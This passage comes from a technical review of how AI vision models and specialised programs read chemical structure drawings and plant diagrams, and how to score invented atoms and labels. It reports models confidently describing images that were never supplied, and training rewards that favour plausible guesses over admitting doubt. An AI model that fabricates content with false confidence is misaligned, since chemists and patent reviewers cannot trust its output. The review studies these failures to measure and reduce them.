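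For Claude models before version 4.7, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. The page shrinks to 1,447 by 840 pixels, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 patches. The label's new height is

30 × 1,447 / 5,485 ≈ 7.9 pixels.

The same calculation for other models, at their default settings, gives very different results:

| Model | Page after resizing (pixels) | Height of the label (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
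| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 1,322 × 768 | 7.2 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,447 × 840 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 × 1,190 | 11.2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,520 × 1,464 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5,485 × 3,186 | 30 |

At 7 or 8 pixels, only a few grey dots separate a 6 from an 8. A pipe drawn 3 pixels wide ends up less than one pixel wide, and the gaps in a dashed signal line can close up.

Alimin and Schweidtmann chose a high resolution so that the equipment specifications would be visible. They ran their tests in September 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But under the image-size rules that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish for models of that age, the page would have shrunk to about a quarter of its width. This shrinking may explain some of the disadvantage that Alimin and Schweidtmann found for image input.

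GPT-6 Astra avoids the loss, but the full page takes 17,200 patches, which OpenAI bills as 20,640 tokens. Cutting the page into quarters and sending them separately costs less. A recent Claude model then receives the label at nearly 28 pixels, although pipes that cross a cut have to be matched up afterwards. Developers can also set Anthropic's service to reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it, but this doesn't work for a PDF, because the service turns the pages into images at a size the user can't control.

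OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about small details. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends requesting the original resolution for dense scans and tiny labels, because it preserves small signals that "often get lost". GPT-5.4 doesn't do this by default. OpenAI's guide to image input also says its models have trouble with small text and with telling solid lines from dashed ones. Anthropic warns that Claude might hallucinate on images under 200 pixels. A tight crop of a single structure can be that small, so it is worth enlarging before upload. Enlarging spreads the drawing over more patches, although it adds no detail.

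These warnings are not measurements, and resizing can't explain every error. SEAM's drawings were small enough to avoid resizing under all the limits above, yet GPT-5 scored 15 points lower on them than on SMILES.

Detail can also disappear inside the vision encoder, where no size rule would reveal it. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) added trainable weights to the encoder of a Qwen model and trained it on structure drawings. This should have raised accuracy if the encoder was discarding chemical detail that training could recover. Accuracy did not change. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the encoder wasn't the main obstacle there.

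Some services shrink large pages enough to make labels illegible. We don't know how many invented parts this causes in chemical drawings, because nobody seems to have published a test that varied only label size and counted the invented parts. For a clean drawing of a single molecule, lost detail is probably not the main cause.

### Connections that the model has to infer from lines

A model has to follow lines to work out the connections in a drawing, but not in a text version. If this step is the weak point, models should identify the parts well but get the connections between them wrong.

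On other kinds of diagram, models identify items more accurately than connections. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 19,200 diagrams by computer, including food webs, computer networks, electrical circuits and route maps, and kept 1,200 for testing. Each model had to list every item and every connection. The F1 score combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the diagram's contents that it found, so both fabrications and omissions lower it. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on items and 81.1% on connections. The gap was much wider for open models. The stronger ones generally scored above 95% on items, but Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 54.7% on connections.

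Misidentifying an item also makes its connections wrong, so some of GPT-5.6's gap comes from its errors on items. Even if it had followed every line perfectly, it would have got both ends right only about 94% of the time (0.968 × 0.968). Errors in following the lines therefore account for roughly 13 of the 19 missing points. The diagrams averaged about 13 items each, far fewer than a typical plant drawing has.

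Guo and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's connection score from 46.1% to 91.6% by training it to list the items first and then find the connections from a few of them at a time. On diagrams from an outside collection, the same method reached only 53.2% to 68.6%. Splitting the task in two lowered GPT-5.6's score, so a two-step prompt may not fix connection errors in a strong model.

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of several small open models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, to find out where information about lines is lost. Their diagrams had only five labelled shapes, joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 81.2% of questions about whether two shapes were connected, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 53.9% on the direction of the arrow, hardly better than guessing, and 55.9% on whether a path of several arrows led from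 one shape to another.

Yoshida and colleagues then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the numbers inside the model. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information in an accessible form. In the vision encoder, probes could recover the properties of single shapes, and did so better in deeper layers, but probes for arrows stayed close to chance in every layer. In the language model, the probes for arrows improved sharply at the words in the question that named the shapes concerned.

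This suggests that the model assembles much of its information about a connection only after a question specifies the two ends. It also limits the comparison with a caption, because the language model can use different parts of the visual tokens for different questions. A request to transcribe a whole diagram doesn't specify any pair of ends, which may make connections harder to recover, though Yoshida and colleagues did not test this.

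The probes could also recover the direction of an arrow, even though the model's answers on direction were close to chance. So the information had reached the language model, but the model failed to use it. When Yoshida and colleagues corrupted the parts where probes had done well, some of the model's answers changed, which shows that it relies on some of these signals.

There is good evidence that models read the connections in line diagrams less reliably than the items. P&IDs resemble the test diagrams fairly closely, with tagged symbols joined by lines, so the finding probably applies to them. Drawings of molecules are less similar, because their bonds are short and rarely cross, but most of their carbon atoms are unlabelled corners. If a model misses a bend in a chain, it omits an atom as well as a bond, and if it reads an extra bend, it adds an atom that is not in the drawing.

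### Completing an uncertain reading with something familiar

A language model learns which tokens usually follow others, including in descriptions of molecules and chemical plant equipment. When the image is unclear, these learned patterns can determine what the model reports. They usually help, as they do when a person reads a smudged word. If they also cause fabrications, the invented parts should be chemically plausible, and the model should mistake rare structures for common ones more often than the reverse.

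In *LLM-based Control Code Generation using Image Recognition*, from 2023, ChatGPT read the DEXPI reference P&ID and wrote control code with an input called `PV_4712_01`, a label that does not appear on the drawing. The drawing does have a pump P4712, and PV is a standard abbreviation for "process variable", so the model seems to have combined a number from the page with a common naming pattern.

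The best evidence that models can produce such content without a picture comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, which the team calls a mirage. When the team added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

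When asked for the systematic name of "this chemical structure", Gemini 3 Pro described a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, numbered its atoms, worked out the stereochemistry step by step and arrived at (2R)-1-methylpyrrolidine-2-carboxylic acid, a real compound closely related to the amino acid proline. When asked about a circuit diagram, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an audio amplifier built around a common chip, the LM386, and quoted labels from it.

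The models did not always invent the most ordinary possibility. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images, and it reported diseases far more often than normal results. Healthy scans are common in hospitals, but people who post a scan with a question are usually asking about a disease. By analogy, a model might complete an unclear drawing to resemble molecules from exam questions and textbooks, which are not necessarily the most common ones in patents.

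The exact rates call for some caution because GPT-5 judged the replies, and it counted any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt as a mirage. Each category had only ten questions, too few to give a reliable rate for chemistry. The study also tested none of the strongest models available in late 2026.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images or videos removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores on average. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, because most questions were multiple choice. On a microscopy benchmark, for example, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Scores above chance must come from clues in the questions or from the models having seen the questions during training. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters,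 trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, outscored radiologists on the chest X-ray benchmark.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that a model proceeding as if an image were there uses clues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the added instruction could have changed its answers in other ways.

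The mirage study shows that a model can produce a detailed, plausible structure from the prompt alone. If an upload fails partway through a batch of drawings, the model could therefore invent structures for the missing ones. The study doesn't show how often this happens when a drawing is present but partly unclear.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in answers that models gave with the image present. They ran each question with and without its image and labelled an answer as a mirage if both runs gave the same result in similar words. A simple probe predicted this label from the model's internal numbers with 72.2% accuracy for one small open model and 61.2% for a larger one, where guessing would give 50%. The label is imperfect because a model may use the image when it is present and still reach the same answer without it.

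Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns learned from text and another in which it builds up false visual content and answers from that. If so, removing captions and compound names from a page could prevent fabrications that come from text, but not those that come from false visual content. They found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder, so the problem seems to arise in the language model.

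The closest evidence for bias towards common molecules is in *OCSU* (2025), which examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained to name the functional groups in a drawing, such as an acid or an amine. The model did well overall (F1 of 97.32%), but the groups it got wrong at least 20% of the time were generally rare in its training data. The analysis doesn't show which groups the model named instead, and rare groups may be harder to read for other reasons.

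One way to test this would be to pair a common molecule with a rare one that differs by a single atom, draw both in the same way, and count how often a model mistakes each for the other. No one seems to have run this test on drawings, so the idea that models tend to misread rare molecules as familiar ones is plausible but unproven. There is even less evidence for plant diagrams. Alimin and Schweidtmann note that P&IDs are often confidential, so models may have seen few of them in training. Any "usual layout" in a model's output may come from textbook examples.

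### What chemical training changes

How well a model reads a drawing depends on the drawings it was trained on. In *Fine-tuning DeepSeek-OCR-2 for Molecular Structure Recognition*, Tang, Dang and Wang (2026) trained DeepSeek's document-reading model to write a SMILES string for each structure drawing. They first trained only small sets of added weights. They then trained most of the model itself on 800,000 drawings, three quarters of them computer renderings and the rest from patents. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent on four of their test sets, with the specialised program MolScribe for comparison.

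| Drawings | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | MolScribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer renderings (Indigo) | 0.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 97.5 |
| Chemical catalogue (UOB) | 0.2 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 87.9 |
| US patents (USPTO) | 0.0 | 50.6 | 61.0 | 92.6 |
| Journal articles (ACS) | 0.0 | 24.8 | 29.9 | 71.9 |

A model that reads printed pages can thus be useless on molecules until it has trained on them. Most of the improvement came in the first stage, from relatively small changes to the model. This suggests that the original model already extracted enough information from images to support a fair amount of chemistry, but could not turn that information into a structure.

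The zeros show that training exposure matters for accuracy, but not that a lack of exposure makes a model invent things. Tang, Dang and Wang don't report what the untrained model wrote. It may have produced plausible but wrong molecules, which would be fabrication, or it may have been unable to write SMILES. General models such as GPT and Claude also start from a better position, since they can all write SMILES.

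Training on one kind of drawing doesn't carry over fully to another. Tang, Dang and Wang trained their model without drawings from journals, and it did worst on those. The gap was larger for Guan and colleagues, whose starting model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got more than 91% of computer renderings right but less than 16% of the drawings in three sets from journals and patents. Adding labelled real drawings to the training data helped more than anything else they tried. It also reduced the differences between three base models, from 21 percentage points with no real drawings to 6 when they made up 70% of the data.

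A high score on clean renderings is poor evidence that a model can read a scanned patent. Makers of commercial models don't generally disclose how many structure drawings they train on, or what kind, so a user has to test a model on drawings from the collection they want it to read.

### No reward for leaving a gap

A person copying a blurred structure can put a question mark beside the part they can't read, but a model learns to do this only if its training rewards it. If models invent parts because their training didn't reward marking gaps, they should return complete structures whether or not the drawing is legible, and rewarding them for marking gaps should make them invent less.

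The training of specialised programs does have this bias. Tang, Dang and Wang gave their model a full SMILES string as the only correct output for every drawing. Lyu and Ke's reward formula makes the incentive easy to calculate. During part of the training, each answer earns 0.1 for being valid, up to 0.5 for its similarity to the correct molecule, and 0.4 for an exact match:

reward = 0.1 × valid + 0.5 × similarity + 0.4 × exact match

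A wrong molecule with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A reply that part of the drawing is unreadable scores 0 because it isn't a valid SMILES string, so a plausible guess always scores higher than admitting doubt.

In Lyu and Ke's training data, the SMILES placeholder `*` marks variable groups and open attachment points that are in the drawing. It could also stand for an unreadable atom, but the program has no training examples that use it to express doubt.

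The reward is still a reasonable choice. Lyu and Ke's program got between 91.4% and 92.0% of structures exactly right, averaged over ten test sets, compared with 82.4% for MolScribe. Guessing is the best policy when a score counts only exact matches, because a blank and a wrong molecule both get zero. But users can't tell the guesses from the confident readings.

The argument is weaker for general models, since their makers don't publish the rewards they use. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to skip the image because training rewards a correct answer no matter how the model reached it, but they did not test this. They noticed that the companies' chat applications reported a missing image more often than the same models did when called directly by software. Stating that there was one attachment seemed to remove the difference. So these models can report that something is missing,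 but whether they do depends heavily on the surrounding instructions.

This explanation is still a conjecture for chemical drawings. Researchers could test it by obscuring one label in each of a set of drawings, training two copies of a model on them, and rewarding only one copy for marking the label as unreadable. No published study seems to have done this. Users can prompt a model to write a specific mark, such as `[?]`, wherever a label or bond is unclear, but how reliably models would do so is unknown.

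## Scoring a reading so that invented parts count

A program or a chemist scores a reading by comparing the model's output with a reference, a structure that someone has already checked against the drawing. Suppose the drawing shows paracetamol, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, and a model returns `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)c(Cl)c1`. The output has no misreadings or omissions, but it has one fabrication, a chlorine atom on the ring next to the OH group. Depending on the measure, this output can score 100%, zero or something in between.

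### Validity and similarity

The chlorine output is valid SMILES. A toolkit such as RDKit can parse it, because a ring carbon can bond to chlorine as well as to hydrogen. A validity check doesn't compare the output with the reference, so a high validity rate shows only that a model can write SMILES. In *MarkushGrapher-2*, Strohmeyer, Morin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 450 structure drawings from Japanese patents. 74% of its answers were valid but only 19% were correct, so about three in four of the valid answers were wrong.

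A validity rate also counts some answers as failures when the model invented nothing. On Markush drawings, GPT-5 sometimes replied that it could not work out the structure and asked for a clearer drawing. That reply counts as a failure just as one DeepSeek-OCR answer does, which was a repetitive string followed by an essay on how to improve your English.

Fingerprint similarity does use the reference. A fingerprint records the small fragments that a molecule contains. The Morgan fingerprint of radius 2, a common choice, starts from each atom in turn and records the atom alone, then its surroundings out to one bond, then out to two. If the reference has *a* different fragments, the output has *b*, and they share *c*, the formula for Tanimoto similarity in *ChemVLR* (2026) is

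similarity = c / (a + b − c)

Paracetamol has 21 different fragments, the chlorine output has 27, and they share 17. The similarity is therefore

17 / (21 + 27 − 17) = 17 / 31 ≈ 0.55.

Software often packs the fragments into a fixed number of bits, which can change the result slightly. The choice of fingerprint matters more, so a similarity score means little unless the paper names the fingerprint. At radius 1, the same two molecules score 14 / 20 = 0.70. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026), a paper on predicting structures from infrared spectra, reports average scores of 0.754, 0.603 and 0.558 for the same predictions under three different fingerprints.

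The formula gives the same result if the two molecules swap places. If the drawing had contained the chlorine and the model had left it out, the similarity would still be 0.55, so this score can't be used to distinguish a fabrication from an omission.

Even a similarity of 1.0 doesn't prove that two structures are identical. *ChemVLR* uses it as a proxy for an exact match, and *Atom-Level Optical Chemical Structure Recognition with Limited Supervision* (2024) counts a structure as correct if its ECFP6 fingerprint, roughly a Morgan fingerprint of radius 3, equals the reference's. But decane (a chain of ten carbons) and undecane (a chain of eleven) have the same fingerprint if it records only which fragments occur, not how often. A model that adds a carbon to a long chain can therefore be scored as correct. Krasnov, Barnabas and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing software tools for optical chemical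 structure recognition*, reject similarity scores for patent work because a compound that is merely similar to a new one doesn't affect its novelty.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the reference that the output contains, and precision is the share of the output that belongs to the reference. Counting atoms other than hydrogen, the chlorine output scores

recall = matched atoms / atoms in the reference = 11 / 11 = 100%

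precision = matched atoms / atoms in the output = 11 / 12 ≈ 91.7%

The figures for bonds are the same, since the output has all 11 bonds of the reference and one extra. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 95.7%. The chlorine lowers precision and F1 but not recall.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, report recall for atoms and bonds but not precision. They acknowledge that recall doesn't penalise extra atoms or bonds, so they interpret it alongside exact match. Their recall figures alone would not show whether a model had invented atoms or bonds.

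Both measures require matching atoms in the output to atoms in the reference. Jin and colleagues use the largest substructure the two molecules share to match them. *ChemScraper* (2023) instead pairs atoms by their position on the page. If an atom in the output has no partner, it counts as extra and lowers precision.

On the drawing style hardest for *ChemScraper*'s program, F1 was 99.65% for atoms and 99.01% for bonds, but small errors added up, so only 81% of molecules were completely right.

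Some papers use the same terms for whole structures. Krasnov and colleagues count a wrong structure as a false positive and an image with no output as a false negative. On 400 images, MolScribe got 348 structures right and 52 wrong, which gave it 87% precision and 100% recall. Its recall was 100% only because it returned a structure for every image. If each wrong structure had also counted as a failure to find the right one, recall would have been 87% too. A structure with a missing atom also counts as a false positive, so not all the false positives are fabrications.

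### Exact match and stereochemistry

Since a molecule can have many SMILES strings, an exact-match score compares the canonical forms of the output and the reference:

accuracy = outputs whose canonical string equals the reference's / all drawings

The chlorine output scores zero because its canonical string differs from paracetamol's. That score is right for anyone who needs the correct compound, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

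In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) checked one automated run. They found that, for one paper, every correct structure came from looking up the compound's name in PubChem, not from the drawing.

The result also depends on which differences the scorer ignores. In one example from Yang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every bond in a benzene ring as aromatic, while the drawing showed alternating single and double bonds. The two descriptions are chemically equivalent, but the benchmark's graph score compares atoms and bonds directly, so it counted the answer as wrong.

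Stereochemistry causes the largest differences of this kind. Andonian and colleagues describe three conventions. The strictest requires the correct arrangement around every stereocentre (an atom whose neighbours can be arranged in two mirror-image ways) and the correct cis or trans form of every double bond. The second ignores cis and trans, and the third ignores all stereochemistry. Two small molecules show the effect:

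| Drawing | Output | Strictest | Cis/trans ignored | All ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine without wedges, `CC(N)C(=O)O` | One mirror-image form, `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` | wrong | wrong | right |
| *trans*-2-Butene, `C/C=C/C` | *cis*-2-Butene, `C/C=C\C` | wrong | right | right |

The alanine output includes an invented stereochemical assignment, which a score that ignores stereochemistry does not penalize. Yang and colleagues found a real case in which DECIMER added chirality to a molecule that has none.

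OCSRGlyph, the single-molecule program from Andonian and colleagues, scored 93.8%, 93.9% and 96.2% under the three conventions on 5,719 US patent drawings. An older program in their comparison had published scores of 65.7% under the strictest convention and 91.5% with all stereochemistry ignored.

The effect is smaller when few of the drawings show stereochemistry. Only 6.4% of the patent drawings in IP5-M, the main test set in *MarkushGrapher-2*, show it, and counting it lowered that model's score from 53.7% to 51.5%. Strohmeyer and colleagues, Krasnov and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all leave stereochemistry out of their headline scores. MolScribe's developers ignore only the cis-trans distinction. Accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat stereochemistry the same way.

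### A Markush score that ignored extra parts

In a Markush structure, a model can also invent labels, variable attachment points and repeat brackets. Strohmeyer and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the underlying molecule matches and the Markush features are "correctly represented". Andonian and colleagues found that the scoring program Strohmeyer's group released is more lenient than that.

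The program first pairs the separate fragments of the output with those of the reference. It then compares their skeletons, substituting a carbon for each variable group and ignoring stereochemistry. Finally, it checks that every label, variable attachment and repeat unit in the reference also appears in the output. It never checks whether the output contains extra ones, so the score is close to recall, although the paper reports it as accuracy.

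Take the Markush version of paracetamol from earlier, `Oc1ccc([*])cc1 |$;;;;;R1;;$|`, and suppose that a model returns

`Oc1ccc([*])cc1 |$;;;;;R1;;$,Sg:n:5:n:ht|`

The added field lets R1 repeat *n* times, so the output covers compounds that the drawing doesn't. The output would still pass under these rules because the skeleton matches and R1 is on the right atom.

The program can also miss features that a model has put in the wrong place. In an example from Andonian and colleagues, a benzene ring carries R1, R2 and a methyl group that can attach at either position next to R1. The model swapped R1 and R2, which put the methyl's allowed positions next to R2. Because the ring is symmetrical, the labels match if it is flipped over, and the methyl's positions match if it isn't. The program checked the labels and the methyl's positions separately, so it accepted the answer even though they don't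 both match in the same orientation.

To close these gaps, Andonian and colleagues, who work at the company Edison Scientific, proposed a stricter test in July 2026. It treats each structure as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the links between them, and accepts the output only if a single matching of atoms makes everything agree:

1. The test parses both strings and puts the atoms of each in canonical order. It rejects the output if it can't read it or if the number of atoms, bonds or fragments differs. The chlorine output fails here, with 12 atoms against 11.
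2. It describes each atom by properties such as its element and charge, and by its neighbours and the bonds to them. Two atoms can match only if their descriptions are the same.
3. It searches for a way to pair every atom in the reference with one in the output so that bonded atoms stay bonded in the same way and unbonded atoms stay unbonded. Metacetamol, which has paracetamol's OH group on the adjacent ring carbon, passes the first step but fails here.
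4. It uses this pairing to transfer the reference's labels, attachment points and repeat units to the output, where they must agree exactly. The extra repeat field on R1 fails here.

For an ordinary molecule, the stricter test should give the same result as an exact match that includes stereochemistry. The results can differ for Markush structures, because the stricter test checks for both missing and invented annotations.

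Andonian and colleagues applied both scores to 3,821 predictions from intermediate runs. The scores differed on 566, and in 541 of these the older score accepted an answer that the stricter one rejected. The underlying molecule was right in all 541, and the errors were swapped labels, extra labels, moved attachment points, and added or wrong repeat units. They don't report how many there were of each, so it's unclear how many of the 541 contained invented parts.

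MarkushGlyph's own score on 878 drawings from IP5-M fell from 58.2% to 52.1% under the stricter test, partly because that test also counts stereochemistry. Neither score covers the text that lists what each label may stand for, so neither changes if a model adds an option to the list for R1.

### Counting additions, misreadings and omissions

Exact match gives only an upper limit on how often a model invents something. If a model gets 60% of structures right, anywhere from 0% to 40% of its readings could contain a fabrication. Even the upper limit holds only for the content that the score checks.

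A test made up only of molecule drawings can't reveal structures invented from images without a molecule, so it should include some plots and tables. Gulluoglu and colleagues had an AI agent build an extraction pipeline around MolScribe and run it on whole papers. The pipeline turned the axis of a plot into a long hydrocarbon chain and equilibrium constants labelled *K* into potassium atoms.

Published error categories don't isolate additions either. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026) sorts wrong answers into invalid output, Markush errors, stereochemistry errors, wrong salts and wrong skeletons, with the last group covering everything else. The invented chlorine would go in that group, along with missing and misread atoms. *RxnExBench* (2026), which covers reactions, sorts errors into missing fields, wrong SMILES and wrong content.

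To isolate additions, a tally has to compare the output with the drawing item by item. The simplest way is to have a toolkit draw the output in the same orientation as the original and pair the parts by position. Each part is then correct (C), misread (M), omitted (O) or added (A). A part is misread if it is in the right place but has the wrong identity, or if it has the wrong attachment point. An added or omitted group and the bond that attaches it count as one item. Here is the tally for four possible outputs from the paracetamol drawing, with similarity again based on the Morgan fingerprint of radius 2.

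| Output | A | M | O | Atom precision | Atom recall | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)c(Cl)c1` (extra chlorine) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 91.7% | 100% | 0.55 |
| `CC(=O)Nc1ccccc1` (no OH) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 90.9% | 0.60 |
| `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(F)cc1` (OH read as F) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.62 |
| `CC(=O)Nc1cccc(Cl)c1` (no OH, extra chlorine) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.44 |

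All four strings are valid, but none is an exact match. The last two have the same precision and recall, so they can be told apart only by the position of the error. The third has fluorine where the drawing has OH, which is a misreading. The fourth has chlorine on a carbon that has no group attached in the drawing, so it is the only one of the two with an addition.

The tally gives two useful rates. The share of the output that is invented is

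A / (C + M + A)

and the share of drawings with at least one addition shows how many extracted structures contain something invented. Refusals and unreadable strings need their own count, because treating them as omissions would make a cautious model look careless.

A small test can miss a rare error. If a model adds invented parts to 3% of drawings, the chance that a random sample of 100 drawings contains no invented parts is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Finding none in 100 drawings is therefore compatible with a fabrication rate of up to about 3%.

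## Reading drawings of molecules and molecule families

On clean drawings, the best specialised OCSR programs get more than nine structures in ten exactly right. General vision-language models were far behind in 2025. They have improved a great deal since, but how much of the gap remains depends on the drawings, the notation used for the answer and the model.

### How specialised programs work

Early programs such as OSRA used hand-written rules and templates, which Yang and colleagues describe as sensitive to noise, resolution and drawing style. Current programs use neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of drawings with known structures.

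OCSRGlyph, the single-molecule program that Andonian and colleagues released in July 2026, writes a SMILES string directly:

1. An image encoder takes the drawing at a resolution of 384 pixels and converts it into vectors.
2. A decoder writes the string one character at a time, from a set of 101. It always takes the most probable character, given the image and the string so far.
3. A clean-up step deletes stray hydrogen atoms, and RDKit puts the string into canonical form.

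The clean-up step removes unbonded hydrogen atoms that the decoder occasionally invents. A simple rule can do this because a lone hydrogen hardly ever belongs in such a drawing. A similar rule couldn't remove an invented chlorine from a ring, because many real molecules have a chlorine on a ring.

To write a string, the decoder also has to keep track of details that a drawing shows at a glance. In the ring of paracetamol, `c1ccc(O)cc1`, it writes eight characters between the `1` that opens the ring and the `1` that closes it. If it leaves out one `c`, the ring has five members, and RDKit rejects the string because double bonds can't alternate around five carbons.

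MolScribe, from 2023, builds a graph of atoms and bonds instead. Its decoder first lists each atom or label with its position in the image. A second component then takes the atoms in pairs and predicts whether a bond joins them, and of what type. Paracetamol has 11 atoms besides hydrogen, which make 55 pairs, and 11 of those pairs have a bond. Ordinary software then spells out abbreviations such as Ph, works out the stereochemistry from the wedges and positions, and assembles the molecule. In this kind of output, the OH group of paracetamol might look like this:

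```
{"id": 8, "atom": "O", "point_2d": [352, 60]}
{"atom1": 7, "atom2": 8, "bond_type": "single"}
```

The coordinates tie every atom to a place on the drawing. If the program has added an atom, a person can look at that place and find a stray mark or blank paper, whereas a SMILES string gives no location. But graph builders can misread nearby lettering as atoms. In the automated run described earlier, MolScribe read equilibrium constants labelled *K* as potassium.

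Whether a program writes strings or builds graphs probably matters less than which drawings it trained on. Yang and colleagues conclude that building a graph makes a program more robust, and graph builders took the top three places on their drawings from journals. But MolGrapher, which also builds a graph, got 20.33% of those drawings right, less than the 22.84% for DECIMER, which writes strings. MolParser, which also writes strings, beat the graph builder MolScribe by 76.9% to 66.4% on WildMol, a set of 10,000 real-world drawings, according to figures compiled by Strohmeyer and colleagues, though MolParser's developers built that set.

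### Errors on clean patent drawings

OCSRGlyph got 93.8% of 5,719 drawings from US patents exactly right, including stereochemistry. RDKit could parse the reference structure for 5,704 of them, and on these the program made 344 errors:

| Error | Drawings | Share of errors | Share of drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connectivity | 196 | 57% | 3.4% |
| Only the stereochemistry wrong | 136 | 40% | 2.4% |
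| Invalid SMILES | 12 | 3% | 0.2% |

Software would reject only the 12 invalid strings. The other 332 wrong answers were valid structures, so about one drawing in 17 gave a wrong structure without any warning. Wrong connectivity covers missing, extra and misread atoms as well as misplaced bonds, so at most 3.4% of the drawings gave a valid structure with an invented atom or group, and the true figure is probably well below that. In some of the 136 stereochemistry errors, the program may also have invented an arrangement that the drawing leaves open.

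Andonian and colleagues raised the score mainly by changing the training data. Training on about 1.7 million ordinary drawings gave an accuracy of around 90%. With the same network and number of training steps, showing the program 50,000 drawings rich in stereochemistry more often raised this to 93.5%, and a larger selection of such drawings raised it to 93.8%. They think more such drawings would easily fix the remaining stereochemistry errors. That seems optimistic, since the 136 errors come from the finished program and the last addition gained only 0.3 points.

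About 680,000 of the training drawings also came from US patents. None of them was in the test set, but they share its drawing style, so the 93.8% figure measures how well the program reads drawings in a style it was trained on.

General models did badly on patent drawings in 2025, even those of single molecules. On 450 drawings from Japanese patents, GPT-5 got 19.2% right, compared with 76.2% for MolScribe.

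### Drawings from journals

MolRecBench-Wild, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, is a much harder test. They started from 820 papers in seven journals, including *Angewandte Chemie* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Software cropped about 7,000 structures from the pages, and the team labelled 6,548 of them for difficulty. They then selected 5,029 spread evenly across the range of difficulty, so the set has a larger share of hard drawings than a typical paper.

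There are 37 difficulty labels, 18 for how the drawing looks and 19 for the chemistry it expresses. At least one label applies to 93.29% of the drawings, and 42% have labels of both types. The table shows six of the labels. Its last column gives plausible ways a model could come to invent part of a structure, not results from the benchmark.

| Label | Type | In the drawing | What a model might invent |
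|---|---|---|---|
| Added arrow, box or text | visual | an energy value beside the structure | an atom, from a letter in the note |
| Crossing bonds | visual | one bond passes over another | a carbon where they cross |
| Incomplete molecule | visual | the edge of the picture cuts through a bond | a methyl group at the cut end |
| Charge symbol | chemical | a plus or minus sign in a circle | an oxygen, from the circle |
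| Wavy bond | chemical | a bond with undefined stereochemistry | a definite arrangement |
| R at an uncertain position | chemical | a bond from R that ends inside a ring | a fixed position for R |

Yang and colleagues tested 18 systems and scored them in up to three ways. The SMILES score covers only drawings that SMILES can express. For the simplified graph, a model lists the atoms and common bond types. The full graph adds unusual bonds and repeat brackets. These are the percentages of exact matches for seven of the systems:

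| System | SMILES | Simplified graph | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | 41.05 | 34.47 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.06 | 15.67 | 13.04 |
| Mathpix | 27.88 | – | – |
| InternVL3.5 | 25.60 | 6.88 | 3.08 |
| DECIMER 2.2 | 22.84 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 19.68 | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| GPT-4o | 7.94 | 3.74 | 2.94 |

Even MolScribe, the best system on SMILES, got fewer than half right. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat three specialised systems (DECIMER, MolGrapher and OCSU) and the commercial tool Mathpix. The vision-language models ChemVLM and ChemDFM-X scored only 4.79% and 9.75%, despite being fine-tuned for chemistry.

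It is tempting to set MolScribe's 41% beside OCSRGlyph's 93.8%, but that would compare two programs as well as two sets of drawings. Andonian and colleagues did not test OCSRGlyph on journal drawings. Other systems have scores on both kinds, from Strohmeyer and colleagues for the first three columns below and Yang and colleagues for the last:

| System | US patents | Japanese patents | WildMol | MolRecBench-Wild |
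|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | 93.1 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 41.1 |
| MolGrapher | 91.5 | 67.5 | 45.5 | 20.3 |
| DECIMER | 59.9 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 | – | 19.2 | – | 19.7 |

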